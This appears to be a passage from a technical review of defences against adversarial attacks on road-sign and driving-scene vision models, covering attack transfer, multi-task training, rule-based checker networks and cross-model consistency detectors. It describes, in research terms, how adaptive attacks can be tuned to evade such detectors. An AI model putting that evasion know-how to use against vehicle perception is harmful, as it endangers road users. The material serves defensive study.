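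An attacker can also exploit transfer, the tendency of a change that fools one model to fool others. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, ranks transfer as easiest between networks with the same architecture but different training data, harder between different architectures trained for the same task, and hardest between networks trained for different tasks. This ordering favours checkers trained for a different task from the main network's, but transfer between tasks is still possible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another survey, lists transfer between segmentation models and object detectors as a known type, and Chen and colleagues measured severe transfer between two such models with the same type of backbone.

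Transfer is also "far from perfect", according to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), and tends to weaken when tested on a wide variety of architectures. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label transfer especially badly. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), researchers altered an image so that a ResNet-50 classifier gave their chosen label with high confidence, but VGG-16, which has a different architecture, still gave the original label. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study of ImageNet networks with the same result.

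This difference probably makes some mistakes easier to prevent than others. An attacker can hide a stop sign from a permissive octagon detector just by damaging the octagon enough that the detector misses it. Passing off a speed-limit sign as a stop sign is closer to a targeted attack, because the attacker has to make a preventive detector find an octagon that isn't there. A change made to fool the main model is less likely to also fool this detector by accident.

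How the networks are trained also matters. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared ordinarily trained and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Attacks transferred less well between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones, and even less well when the adversarially trained networks were larger. Adversarial training could therefore make a checker harder to fool and its errors less like the main model's.

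One difficulty with a knowledge rule is that it needs two related tasks, and networks trained for related tasks may learn the same features. *Sibling-Attack* (2023) reviews evidence that a network trained only to recognise faces also encodes facial attributes, which can be predicted from its hidden layers. The paper's attack uses this connection between the two tasks to transfer better, and it significantly improved on earlier attacks against commercial face-recognition platforms. If an attribute detector is used to check a face recogniser, an attacker can therefore exploit the same relation that makes the rule work.

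Similar models are less of a problem in a system that only raises alarms, and Chen and colleagues found that similar networks can make good detector pairs. If the system has to correct the answer, the designer wants tasks that are logically related and networks that otherwise have as little in common as possible.

### Do extra tasks on a shared backbone help?

The checker that takes the least extra computation is a second output on the main network. The two tasks share a backbone, and each has its own final layers. Training a network this way is called multi-task learning. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta et al., 2020) argued that the extra tasks make the network harder to fool, even though a single attack on the shared layers can reach every output.

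Their theory concerns an attacker who wants to damage all the tasks at once. Each task has a gradient, which points in the direction of pixel changes that increases the task's error fastest. For very small changes, the damage an attacker can do is proportional to the length of the gradient that the attacker follows. To attack M tasks together, the attacker follows the average of M gradients. If the tasks are unrelated, the gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, so the average is shorter by a factor of √M. If every pair of gradients has a correlation of ρ, the vulnerability is proportional to

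√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

The vulnerability, as a fraction of its single-task value, is one over the square root of the effective number of independent votes, calculated with the formula for correlated checkers but using gradients in place of errors. Eleven tasks would cut the vulnerability to 30% of its single-task value if they were unrelated, but only to 74% if their gradients had a correlation of 0.5.

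The theorem covers the average damage per task, so the total can still grow as tasks are added. It also does not cover an attacker who targets a single task. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this attack harms its target more than a joint attack would, and they tested it separately.

The main test used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs, and 11 tasks such as segmentation, depth estimation and edge detection. It compared 110 two-task models, one for each pairing of a main task with one of the other ten as a helper, with models trained on the main task alone. The attacks targeted only the main task, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The helper improved the main task's result under attack in 90 of the 110 cases, by 10.23% on average in relative terms. On clean images, it improved the result in 70 of the 110 cases, by 4.7% on average.

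The results varied widely around the average. One kind of depth estimation improved by 59% with segmentation as its helper task, while another got 17% worse with shading prediction as the helper. Most of the models also remained vulnerable to attack. On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, a model trained only for segmentation scored 48.6 out of 100 on clean images and 5.0 under the strongest attack. A model also trained to reconstruct the input image scored 6.2 under the same attack.

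Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tested the claim on a larger scale in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, training 935 models on combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks and varying the attack, budget and backbone. The benefit appeared when they limited the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares. It was unreliable when they limited the change to each colour value, which is the more common test, and for budgets above 4/255. With the larger backbones, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

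The results in one of their tables are more mixed than the overall verdict. The table covers all 20 pairings of a main task and a helper drawn from five tasks, using the smaller ResNet-18 backbone and an attack budget of 8/255. Eleven pairs were less vulnerable than the main task alone, and nine were more vulnerable. Every helper made segmentation easier to attack, but made models that estimated surface orientation or found the edges where one object hides another harder to attack.

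Another difference is that Mao and colleagues compared the models' results under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues measured how much each model's error grew relative to its error on clean images. Suppose one model's error rises from 1.0 to 6.0 under attack and another's rises from 0.8 to 5.6. The second model has the lower error under attack, but its error grew by a factor of 7 instead of 6, so it counts as more vulnerable on the relative measure. Since the helper tasks often improved clean results, the difference in measures may explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because Ghamizi and colleagues confirmed the benefit under one type of budget with their own measure.

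They propose that the choice of tasks matters more than the number. Their theorem bounds how much vulnerability can rise when a designer adds a task, based on the vulnerability of the new task and of the most vulnerable existing one. Since this is only an upper limit, it shows that adding a fragile task can do harm, but not that it must. In their experiments, vulnerability under a joint attack rose mostly when they added segmentation. Testing every combination of tasks on a large network takes a lot of compute, but they found that results from ResNet-18 predicted those from ResNet-50 well, with a correlation of 0.94.

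They also tried changing how much each task counts during training, so that no task dominates. This made a standard attack less effective but did not make the model more robust. With segmentation as the helper, the standard attack raised a depth-estimation model's error by 574% when the tasks counted equally and by only 125% with the adjusted balance. Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, raised the error by 1,717% when the tasks counted equally and by 1,827% with the adjusted balance.

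Later work has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a clear benefit from combining helper tasks with adversarial training. The method adds a task such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and adjusts training so that the tasks' gradients interfere less with each other. On chest X-rays, the AUC under attack rose from 50%, which is chance level, to 83%. Mao and colleagues had also found that a helper task improved an adversarially trained segmentation model, from 17.1 to 19.5 under their strongest attack. Extra tasks therefore seem more dependable as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it. For images that were corrupted in ordinary ways rather than attacked, *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found only a slight benefit, and only for depth estimation.

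But a network can become harder to fool on its main task and still be a poor source of independent answers. In *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied how many layers the tasks shared and measured how well an attack on one task transferred to the others. Between the lowest and highest levels of sharing on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes, transfer grew 23-fold for attacks on segmentation, tripled for attacks on surface orientation, and nearly doubled for attacks on depth estimation.

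They also showed that fooling every task at once seemed harder than it is partly because the attacks were weak. When an attacker adds up the errors of all the tasks, the segmentation gradient dominates and the attack does little damage to the other tasks. An attack that balances the gradients did the most overall damage to seven of the eight models they tested on NYUv2. A checker that shares the main model's backbone takes little compute to run, but these results give a designer good reason to use a separate one despite the extra compute.

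## How much did checkers help in the road-sign experiments?

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP's road-sign system against 46 attacks and corruptions. The checkers raised accuracy in nearly all tests, often by more than ten points, but lowered it by about one point on clean images. All the attacks were designed to fool either the main model or an imitation of the whole system. None used the checkers' own gradients, so the results apply to an attacker who does not target the checkers directly.

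### The data, the models and the attacks

The experiments used 12 types of German road sign, with 14,880 training images, 972 validation images and 3,888 test images, all cropped to the sign and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The system had 24 rules, one main model and 18 checkers whose input was only the border or the content of the sign. Random guessing among 12 types would be right 8.3% of the time.

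Gürel and colleagues repeated the tests with seven versions of the main model. One had ordinary training, and four had adversarial training with budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 (out of 255). The last two learned from images in which an adversarial patch of 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels covered part of the sign, a defence meant for attacks such as stickers.

A full white-box attack would follow gradients through the main model, the checkers and the vote together. Parts of KEMLP are not differentiable, so they have no gradients to follow. The researchers used three other sources of gradients instead:

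- the main model itself, which they call the white-box attack;
- a substitute for the main model, with the same design and training data;
- a copy of the whole pipeline, made by distillation. They labelled the training images with KEMLP's answers and trained a single network, with the main model's design, to reproduce them.

The road-sign experiments used each of three sources to make pixel attacks of four sizes and ten attacks that imitate effects such as fog. The sticker attack and three natural corruptions bring the total to 46.

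### Stickers on stop signs

For the sticker test, Gürel and colleagues replaced the German stop signs in their data with American ones. They then digitally pasted the stickers designed by Eykholt and colleagues onto the same 40 images of stop signs. The ordinary main model recognised 2 of the 40 (5%), while the system with checkers recognised 35 (87.5%). Both recognised all 40 signs without stickers. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy is wide, from about 74% to 95%, but even its lower end is far above the main model's 5%.

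The four adversarially trained models recognised between 5 and 20 of the stickered signs on their own. With checkers, each recognised 36. The choice of main model hardly affected this result, so the checkers were probably deciding most cases.

Without checkers, the model trained with 5 × 5 patches recognised 36 of the 40 stickered signs, one more than the ordinary model did with 18 checkers. The model trained with 7 × 7 patches recognised only 13, and it also missed 17 of the 40 clean signs. With checkers added, both models recognised all 40 signs, with or without stickers.

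This test favors the checkers because the stickers are on the face of the sign and the border checkers use only its edge. It also contains only stop signs, so a system that always answered "stop" would get a perfect score. The test therefore cannot show whether stickers on another sign would make KEMLP mistake it for a stop sign.

Digital stickers also leave out changes in distance, angle and light. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a physical test of a different defence, which changes how a single classifier learns. The researchers attached two printed horizontal bars to a real "Speed Limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances between 76 cm and 4.6 m. Four networks with standard training classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four designs trained with the new method did so in 12.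 This test was also small, with only one sign, and its patches were made for other models. However, it measured the attack's effect in photographs of a real sign, and KEMLP has no published result of this kind.

### Pixel attacks

The white-box pixel attack took 1,000 steps of 1/255 each, which makes it a thorough attack on the main model. The table shows the percentage of test images that each main model classified correctly, alone and with the checkers.

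| Training of the main model | Clean | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 16 | Size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4 → 98.3 | 67.3 → 85.4 | 43.1 → 71.8 | 13.5 → 48.9 | 3.6 → 26.1 |
| Adversarial, 4 | 97.9 → 97.9 | 87.9 → 92.8 | 68.9 → 79.6 | 38.7 → 57.5 | 8.8 → 28.6 |
| Adversarial, 8 | 93.7 → 96.8 | 84.2 → 92.1 | 71.8 → 81.6 | 43.2 → 59.2 | 13.0 → 30.6 |
| Adversarial, 16 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 78.6 → 91.6 | 71.9 → 85.6 | 56.0 → 68.0 | 19.6 → 32.6 |
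| Adversarial, 32 | 74.7 → 91.5 | 70.2 → 88.6 | 65.6 → 83.2 | 56.2 → 72.0 | 29.0 → 41.9 |
| Patches, 5 × 5 | 97.4 → 97.5 | 57.5 → 83.9 | 28.8 → 68.0 | 5.8 → 45.3 | 0.9 → 24.3 |
| Patches, 7 × 7 | 97.3 → 97.2 | 38.5 → 80.9 | 9.8 → 63.4 | 2.8 → 49.2 | 0.7 → 31.0 |

The checkers improved every result on attacked images. When added to the ordinary main model, they reduced the number of correctly classified clean images by about 43 out of 3,888, but increased the number of correctly classified attacked images by more than 1,100 at size 8.

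As a share of the ordinary model's errors, the net improvement falls from 55% at size 4 to 50% at size 8, 41% at size 16 and 23% at size 32. The attack used only the main model's gradients, so checkers with fully independent errors would have worked as well at size 32 as at size 4, but these evidently did not. Most of them share the main model's network design, which makes the attack likely to transfer to them, and heavy noise may also have spoiled the borders and outlines they rely on.

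Adversarial training alone did about as well as the checkers alone. At every size in the table, at least one adversarially trained model without checkers matched or beat the ordinary model with checkers. The comparison favours the checkers, because the attack used full knowledge of a main model tested on its own but no knowledge of 18 of KEMLP's 19 models.

However, a defender has to choose a training budget in advance, and a large one lowers accuracy on clean images. The model trained at 32 classified only 74.7% of them correctly. Adding checkers raised that to 91.5%, and the combination had the best results of all at sizes 16 and 32. So the strongest systems in these tests used checkers together with adversarial training.

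### Fog, snow and other changes

The clearest evidence for checkers comes from attacks that the main model was not trained on. Gürel and colleagues used five attacks that follow the main model's gradients to produce fog, snow, JPEG compression artefacts, striped textures or elastic distortion instead of ordinary pixel noise. They tested a weaker and a stronger version of each. Across the ten tests, the ordinary model's accuracy ranged from 24% to 60% on its own and from 52% to 80% with the checkers.

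Adversarial training alone didn't help against the stronger fog attack. The ordinary model was right on 34.2% of images, and the model adversarially trained at 8 was right on only 23.6%. Adding checkers raised these figures to 62.8% and 64.0%. Patch training didn't carry over to pixel noise either. The model trained with 5 × 5 patches, which did well against stickers, was right on 28.8% of images under a pixel attack of size 8.

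The researchers tested 15 kinds of natural corruption, which involve no attacker, and reported the three that lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by more than ten points. The checkers raised accuracy from 57.6% to 72.4% on images with altered contrast, from 85.5% to 89.6% with altered brightness, and from 76.2% to 78.1% in fog. The gain in fog may be small because the fog hides the border from the checkers too.

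### Black-box attacks and the cases where checkers did harm

The black-box attacks did less damage to the ordinary main model, so the checkers had fewer errors to correct. At size 8, an attack made on the substitute main model cut the ordinary model's accuracy to 68.0%, and the checkers raised it to 79.5%. But the model with adversarial training at 4 scored 90.2% without any checkers, and its clean accuracy was almost as high as KEMLP's. Adding checkers to it gained only 0.4 points. For a defender worried mainly about transferred pixel noise, a little adversarial training would have been a better choice than 18 checkers.

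In some black-box tests the checkers made things worse:

| Main model's training | Black-box attack | Alone | With checkers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 16 | Pixels, size 32, substitute main model | 73.20 | 70.47 | −2.73 |
| Adversarial, 16 | Pixels, size 32, pipeline copy | 70.09 | 68.44 | −1.65 |
| Adversarial, 32 | Pixels, size 32, substitute main model | 67.77 | 66.77 | −1.00 |
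| Patches, 5 × 5 | Weaker elastic distortion, substitute main model | 87.96 | 86.09 | −1.87 |

The loss of 2.73 points amounts to about 106 images. In each case with a loss, the main model performed fairly well on its own. The checkers probably did not, and sometimes outvoted it when it was right. The losses are small compared with the gains elsewhere, but they suggest that a robust main model needs checkers that are at least as robust.

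### Does gradient masking explain the results?

Some defences seem strong only because of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker, for instance by flattening them or adding steps that have no gradient. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who finds them without using those gradients can defeat the defence. A common warning sign is a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box one.

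Gürel and colleagues argue that KEMLP's robustness doesn't come only from masking, because the checkers also helped under both black-box attacks. These are the results at size 8 with the ordinary main model:

| Source of the gradients | Main model alone | With checkers |
|---|---|---|
| The main model itself | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| A substitute for the main model | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| A distilled copy of the pipeline | 60.5 | 76.2 |

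The white-box attack did the most damage, so the results don't show the warning sign of gradient masking. But there was no reason to suspect masking in the main model, which is an ordinary network with usable gradients. The doubt is about the rest of the pipeline, for which the attackers had no gradients. Their attacks never tried to fool the checkers, so the results can't show whether the checkers are hard to fool.

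The distilled copy was meant to fill this gap, and it probably filled little of it. An attack on a faithful copy of the pipeline should hurt the pipeline more than an attack on one of its 19 parts. This one hurt it less, leaving 76.2% accuracy instead of 71.8%. (The two figures come from systems with different vote weights, so the exact difference means little.)

This may be because the researchers trained the copy on KEMLP's answers to the original training images. KEMLP is right on about 98% of clean test images and presumably on at least as large a share of the training images, so its answers were nearly the same as the true labels. A network trained on them becomes another ordinary sign classifier. It has little chance to learn what the pipeline does when the main model and the checkers disagree, because they almost never disagree on clean images.

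The black-box tests therefore show that the gains are not limited to one set of main-model gradients. They do not show how well the system would withstand an attacker who also targeted the checkers. Black-box attacks that repeatedly query the real system need no gradients, so they could have tested the complete pipeline, but the 46 tests include no such attacks.

### How the set-up favoured the system

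The researchers picked 12 signs that look different from one another and appear often. Including the other 31 types would have made the task harder, both because there would be more signs to tell apart and because some are very similar. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes all the German signs by colour, shape, symbol and text. Some pairs differ in only one of these attributes, so a single wrong attribute can turn one sign into another. To tolerate one error, every pair must differ in at least three. The 2025 paper met this requirement by using only two classes, one that merged eight speed limits and one that contained only the priority-road sign.

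KEMLP's 12 signs include three speed limits, all with the same border. If an attack makes the main model read 50 as 120, only the digit reader can correct the mistake. The published figures are averages over all 12 signs, so they do not show how often the digit reader corrected such mistakes.

The choice of voting weights also favoured the checkers, because the main results use whichever share of flipped answers worked best for each kind of test. This probably inflates some of the numbers, but it doesn't explain the overall improvement, since Gürel and colleagues still report consistent gains with the share fixed at 0.5.

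Oddly, each of the seven main models also has the same clean accuracy, to two decimal places, in the pixel-attack table with a share of 0.8 and the corruption table with a share of 0.2. A higher share should give the checkers more influence, and so more chances to overrule a correct answer. If the clean figures all come from one setting, the checkers may lower clean accuracy at 0.8 by more than the reported 1.1 points.

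### Later work by other groups

No other group appears to have published a re-test of KEMLP, although its code is public. *NeuroShield* (Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) comes closest, testing similar rules on all 43 German signs. Its network has one shared backbone, with separate outputs for the type of sign and for attributes such as shape and colour. The rules operate during training, which penalises the network for assigning high confidence to "stop sign" but lower confidence to "red" and "octagonal".

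Under an iterated pixel attack at 8/255, the rules alone reduced robust accuracy from 25.5% to 19.9%. Combining the rules with adversarial training on the same kind of attack gave 56.0%, compared with 38.65% for adversarial training without rules. But that baseline looks faulty, because its accuracy was only 4.5% on clean images, which should be easier to classify than attacked ones. A sounder comparison uses the models trained on a simpler, one-step attack, whose clean accuracy was over 96%. There the rules raised accuracy under the iterated attack from 35.0% to 42.7%. This supports combining rules with adversarial training, as KEMLP's own results do, but it is little evidence about checkers that have their own backbone.

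*Stop Diverse OOD Attacks* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a "knowledge ensemble" that works differently from KEMLP, despite the similar name. All its models do the same task, and "knowledge" means what they have learned, not logical rules. The system gives more weight to the models that seem best suited to the current attack, and a separate module monitors the inputs for changes in their distribution. The tests used general image collections such as CIFAR-10, with no road signs.

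According to the abstract, the ensemble beats earlier methods "by a large margin", but the detailed results show smaller differences. With eight models and averaged outputs, it beat an earlier ensemble called DVERGE by 0.08 to 0.95 points across six attacks. With five models, DVERGE did better under two of the six. Shi and colleagues also report a robust accuracy of 87.92% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than 12 points above the best model in Bunzel's comparison. The safer figure is the 67.95% in their own table for a similar network under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks.

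Their comparison is more useful as evidence about how to test a group of models. One of the attacks, MORA, is designed for ensembles and adjusts how heavily it targets each member. With the same number of steps, a standard attack reduced the accuracy of GAL, an older ensemble of eight voting models, to 49.6%, while MORA reduced it to 21.7%. The difference was much smaller for DVERGE with eight models and averaged outputs, which kept 59.1% accuracy under the standard attack and 55.7% under MORA. KEMLP could resemble either ensemble, since its tests included no attack designed to beat the vote.

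## Can disagreement between models reveal an attack?

A consistency check only flags inputs on which two models' answers conflict, whereas KEMLP has to find the right label under attack. *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in self-driving cars, describes the technique as cross-checking information against other sources, ideally independent ones, or against properties that should always hold. The technique suits driving systems because they already run several vision models on each camera image.

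### Measuring agreement

The consistency score that Chen and colleagues use compares the labelled boxes from an object detector with those from a segmentation model, which also outlines each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. For example, the area the boxes share might have to be more than half of the total area they cover.

Suppose the object detector reports D objects, the segmentation model reports S, and M of them match. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matching shares, M/D and M/S, which simplifies to

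C = 2M / (D + S)

The score is 1 if every object has a match and 0 if none does. Here are four versions of one street scene, with invented numbers:

| Image | Boxes (D) | Masks (S) | Matches (M) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.95 |
| The attack fools only the object detector, which reports many false objects | 40 | 9 | 3 | 0.12 |
| The attack fools both models in different ways | 40 | 25 | 1 | 0.03 |
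| The attack hides one stop sign from the object detector | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag the second and third images but not the fourth. If neither model detects anything, the formula gives 0/0, so the designer has to decide separately whether to trust an apparently empty road.

### Two models fooled in different ways

Chen and colleagues attacked six object detectors and five segmentation models, which makes 30 pairs of one detector and one segmentation model. On 1,000 images from BDD100k, a public collection of driving scenes, they measured how well each pair's score separated clean images from images made to attack either model in the pair with a budget of 16/255.

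Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. Detection improved as the attack budget grew from 1/255 to 16/255, because stronger attacks made the outputs less consistent. Weaker attacks are harder to detect and do less damage, but they still matter. A budget of 4/255 lowered one object detector's accuracy score from 30.2 to 18.7, which would be dangerous in a car.

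The best pairs were networks with related designs and the same type of backbone, even though attacks transfer easily between them. One reason is that similar networks agree more on clean images, so a low score is more unusual. The other is that an attack makes both networks detect objects that aren't there, but these objects differ in number, label and size, so few of them match. The average score of some pairs fell to almost zero.

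When the networks differ more, the second model keeps more of its correct answers, and some of these presumably still match what remains of the first model's output. Such pairs also agree less before any attack. Mask2Former, one of the segmentation models, reported many false objects even on clean images, so its clean and attacked scores were hard to tell apart. With only 11 models, it isn't clear how much of the difference between pairs is due to similarity rather than to weak individual models.

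Comparing two models can reveal an attack that fools both, as long as they make different mistakes. How often they do depends on the kind of output. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked one image classifier and recorded which label a second one gave. When the attack fooled both, they usually gave the same wrong label. But they sometimes gave different wrong labels, even when the two networks had the same design and starting weights. In one test of such networks, this happened in about 20% of cases. Waseda and colleagues propose that this happens because an attack adds faint patterns typical of several categories, and each network relies on these patterns to a different extent.

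An object detector outputs a label, a position and a size for every object in the scene, so two detectors can disagree in many more ways than two classifiers that each output a single label. Two wrong lists of 30 objects are therefore unlikely to match by accident.

Checking one model against itself takes less compute. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether a classifier keeps its answer after small changes to the image. This check detected attacks less well as they got stronger, with an AUC of 0.83 at 2/255, 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. A strong attack probably moves the image so far into the wrong category that small changes no longer affect the answer. The classifier's confidence was far worse than chance as a warning, with an AUC of 0.023 at 8/255, because the attack made the classifier very confident in its wrong answers.

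Chen and colleagues also compared their check with RobustDet, which changes an object detector's design to make it more robust. Their check flagged 99.9% of attacked images at 20 images a second. RobustDet ran at 11 images a second, and its output was close enough to the true objects on only 19% of attacked images. But these percentages measure different things. On its 19%, RobustDet gave the car a usable list of objects, whereas an alarm only indicates that the car's current list shouldn't be trusted.

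### An attacker who makes the models agree

In the main test, each attack targeted one model and ignored the other. Chen and colleagues also tried a joint attack, which maximises both models' errors, and an adaptive attack, which does the same while trying to make the models' outputs similar. The accuracy columns give mean average precision, out of 100.

| Attack | Object detector's accuracy | Segmentation model's accuracy | Consistency score |
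|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the object detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack did slightly less damage but produced much more agreement between the models. Both models were still almost useless, and the consistency score was five times as high as when the attack targeted the object detector alone. But the score was still well below the clean score, and the AUC stayed at 0.95 at a setting that strongly favoured agreement.

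A better attack could probably lower that figure. The consistency score depends on a count of matching boxes, so it has no smooth gradient for an attacker to follow. Chen and colleagues instead increased the similarity between the two models' raw proposals, before the step that removes duplicate boxes. This doesn't necessarily make the final boxes match, and they acknowledge that their substitute for the score could be improved.

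The accuracy figures in the table match those of an object detector and a segmentation model with different backbones, so this pair was not one of the similar ones that Chen and colleagues recommend. An attacker might find it easier to push two similar networks towards the same wrong output, because they respond to many of the same features. If so, the pairs that best detect ordinary attacks could be among the easier ones for an adaptive attacker to beat.

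All these attacks were also designed to cause as many errors as possible, which makes them easy to notice. An attacker who wants a car to miss one stop sign can leave the other objects alone. In the invented street scene, hiding the sign from the object detector lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.89, and hiding it from both models leaves the score at 0.94. A threshold high enough to flag 0.89 would also flag many clean images. Counting mismatches separately for traffic signs would make the check more sensitive to such an attack, but any sign that one model missed in a clean image could then trigger a false alarm.

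In one physical test, Chen and colleagues printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to fool the object detector and drove a test car towards it from 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the system logged an attack. This shows the check can work on a single object, at least when the attacker ignores the second model.

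An earlier kind of check gives some reason to be cautious about the adaptive result. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) trained a system to flag objects that did not fit the rest of the scene and reported an AUC above 0.95 in most cases. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) then designed attacks to evade this kind of check, and they succeeded more than 80% of the time in most cases.

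### Comparing edges

Outputs of different kinds can't be matched box by box, but they may still have something in common. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the scene, with a segmentation map, which gives each pixel a category such as "road" or "car". The edge of a parked car usually appears as a jump in distance in the depth map, a change of category in the segmentation map, and a change of colour in the camera image.

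The method works in three steps:

1. Extract the edges from the camera image, the depth map and the segmentation map.
2. Compare each pair of edge pictures with a standard measure of structural similarity, and record a warning if the similarity is below that pair's threshold.
3. Flag the image if at least two of the three comparisons give a warning.

One network produces both maps, and the two tasks share its first layers. To make the check more sensitive, Klingner and colleagues also trained the network to produce maps with matching edges. This raised the average detection rate from 70% to 75% on the Cityscapes street scenes.

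They set the thresholds for a false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the percentage of altered images the check flagged, both for an iterated attack on the segmentation task and for random noise. KITTI is another collection of driving scenes.

| Change to the image | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, KITTI | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
| Random noise, KITTI | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
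| Attack, Cityscapes | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Random noise, Cityscapes | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At the two lowest strengths on KITTI, the check flagged attacked images about as often as clean ones. Klingner and colleagues note that attacks of strength up to 4 can fool the network badly without triggering an alarm. They suggest using adversarial training against these small changes and the check against larger ones.

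At every strength, random noise set off the check at least as often as the attack did. An alarm therefore means something has disturbed the image or the network's output, but it isn't good evidence of an attacker. If a camera's images become grainy at night, the false alarm rate could be well above the 5% measured on ordinary images. Those alarms may still be useful, since noise can also make the network's answers worse.

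Klingner and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the check by giving the attack a reward for matching edges. At strength 8 on KITTI, the check flagged 74% of images from an attack on both tasks without this reward, and 76% or 77% with it. The test was too limited to establish their conclusion that even an attacker with full knowledge can't fool the method. They tried only two weights for the reward. The real check uses hard boundaries between categories, which have no gradient, so this attack also used a stand-in, the smoother measure of edge agreement from training.

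### Rejecting answers that break a rule

Knowledge rules can also serve as a consistency check. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses one network to give each image several labels and rejects the image if the labels contradict each other. For instance, it would reject an image labelled both "motorbike" and "animal", because a motorbike is a vehicle and a vehicle is not an animal.

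The network gives each label a value between 0 and 1, so a rule can be partly broken. The penalty for breaking "a motorbike is a vehicle" is

penalty = motorbike × (1 − vehicle)

If an attack raises "motorbike" to 0.9 while "vehicle" stays at 0.2, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If "vehicle" also rises to 0.9, the penalty is 0.09. The system takes a weighted sum of the penalties for all the rules and rejects the image if the sum exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues chose a threshold that rejected about 10% of ordinary validation images.

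One of their tests used photographs of seven kinds of animal, with extra labels such as "mammal" and "carnivore". The table shows the results for a network that also learned the rules during training. Rejecting an image counts as a success if the image was attacked and as an error if it was clean.

| Images | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1% | 93.2% |
| Attacked without access to the network or the rules | 76.7% | 98.3% |
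| Attacked with access to both | 31.7% | 60.7% |

Rejection removed about 93% of the errors from the first attack and 42% from the second. The second attacker knew both the rules and the network's internals, so the comparison doesn't show how much knowing the rules alone helped. An attacker doesn't always need to know them. On a version of the network with only its last layer retrained, a strong standard attack that ignored the rules had a success rate of 47.8% with rejection, compared with 56.8% for the attack that used them.

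The check worked less well on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories that belong to 20 broader groups. With full access, an attacker reduced accuracy to 31.4% without rejection, and rejection raised this only to 37.6%. Melacci and colleagues found that the network often gave an attacked image a wrong category along with the broader group that contains that category. If an attack makes the network label an image as a rose, the network is also likely to label it as a flower, which breaks no rule. The animal rules connected the labels in more varied ways, so it was harder to make every label wrong without breaking a rule.

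### False alarms on the road

The systems of Chen and colleagues and of Klingner and colleagues both process 20 images a second, which is 72,000 an hour. The table gives the number of false alarms at this speed:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3,600 |
| 1% | 720 |
| 0.1% | 72 |
| 0.0014% | 1 |

Klingner and colleagues' 5% false alarm rate makes detectors easier to compare, but at 20 frames a second it would produce one false alarm a second on average, and no car could brake or hand control to its driver that often. An average of one false alarm an hour requires a rate of about 1 in 72,000 frames. Testing for a rate that low is hard, because even a check with a much higher rate of 0.1% would be expected to flag only one of Chen and colleagues' 1,000 clean images.

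The system could wait for several flagged images in a row. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 5% would produce three in a row about nine times an hour. But successive video frames are nearly identical, so whatever made the models disagree on one frame is probably still there in the next. Waiting therefore helps less than this calculation suggests.

For a rough idea of how many attacks a check would catch at such low rates, suppose the scores of clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of attacked images that it catches would then be:

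| AUC | At 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 19% | 5% |

The curves use the AUCs that Chen and colleagues report for their best pair, for the adaptive attack and for the lower limit across all pairs, but real scores may not follow these curves. If they did, a check would miss half of the images altered by the adaptive attack, even at a setting that caused 720 false alarms an hour.

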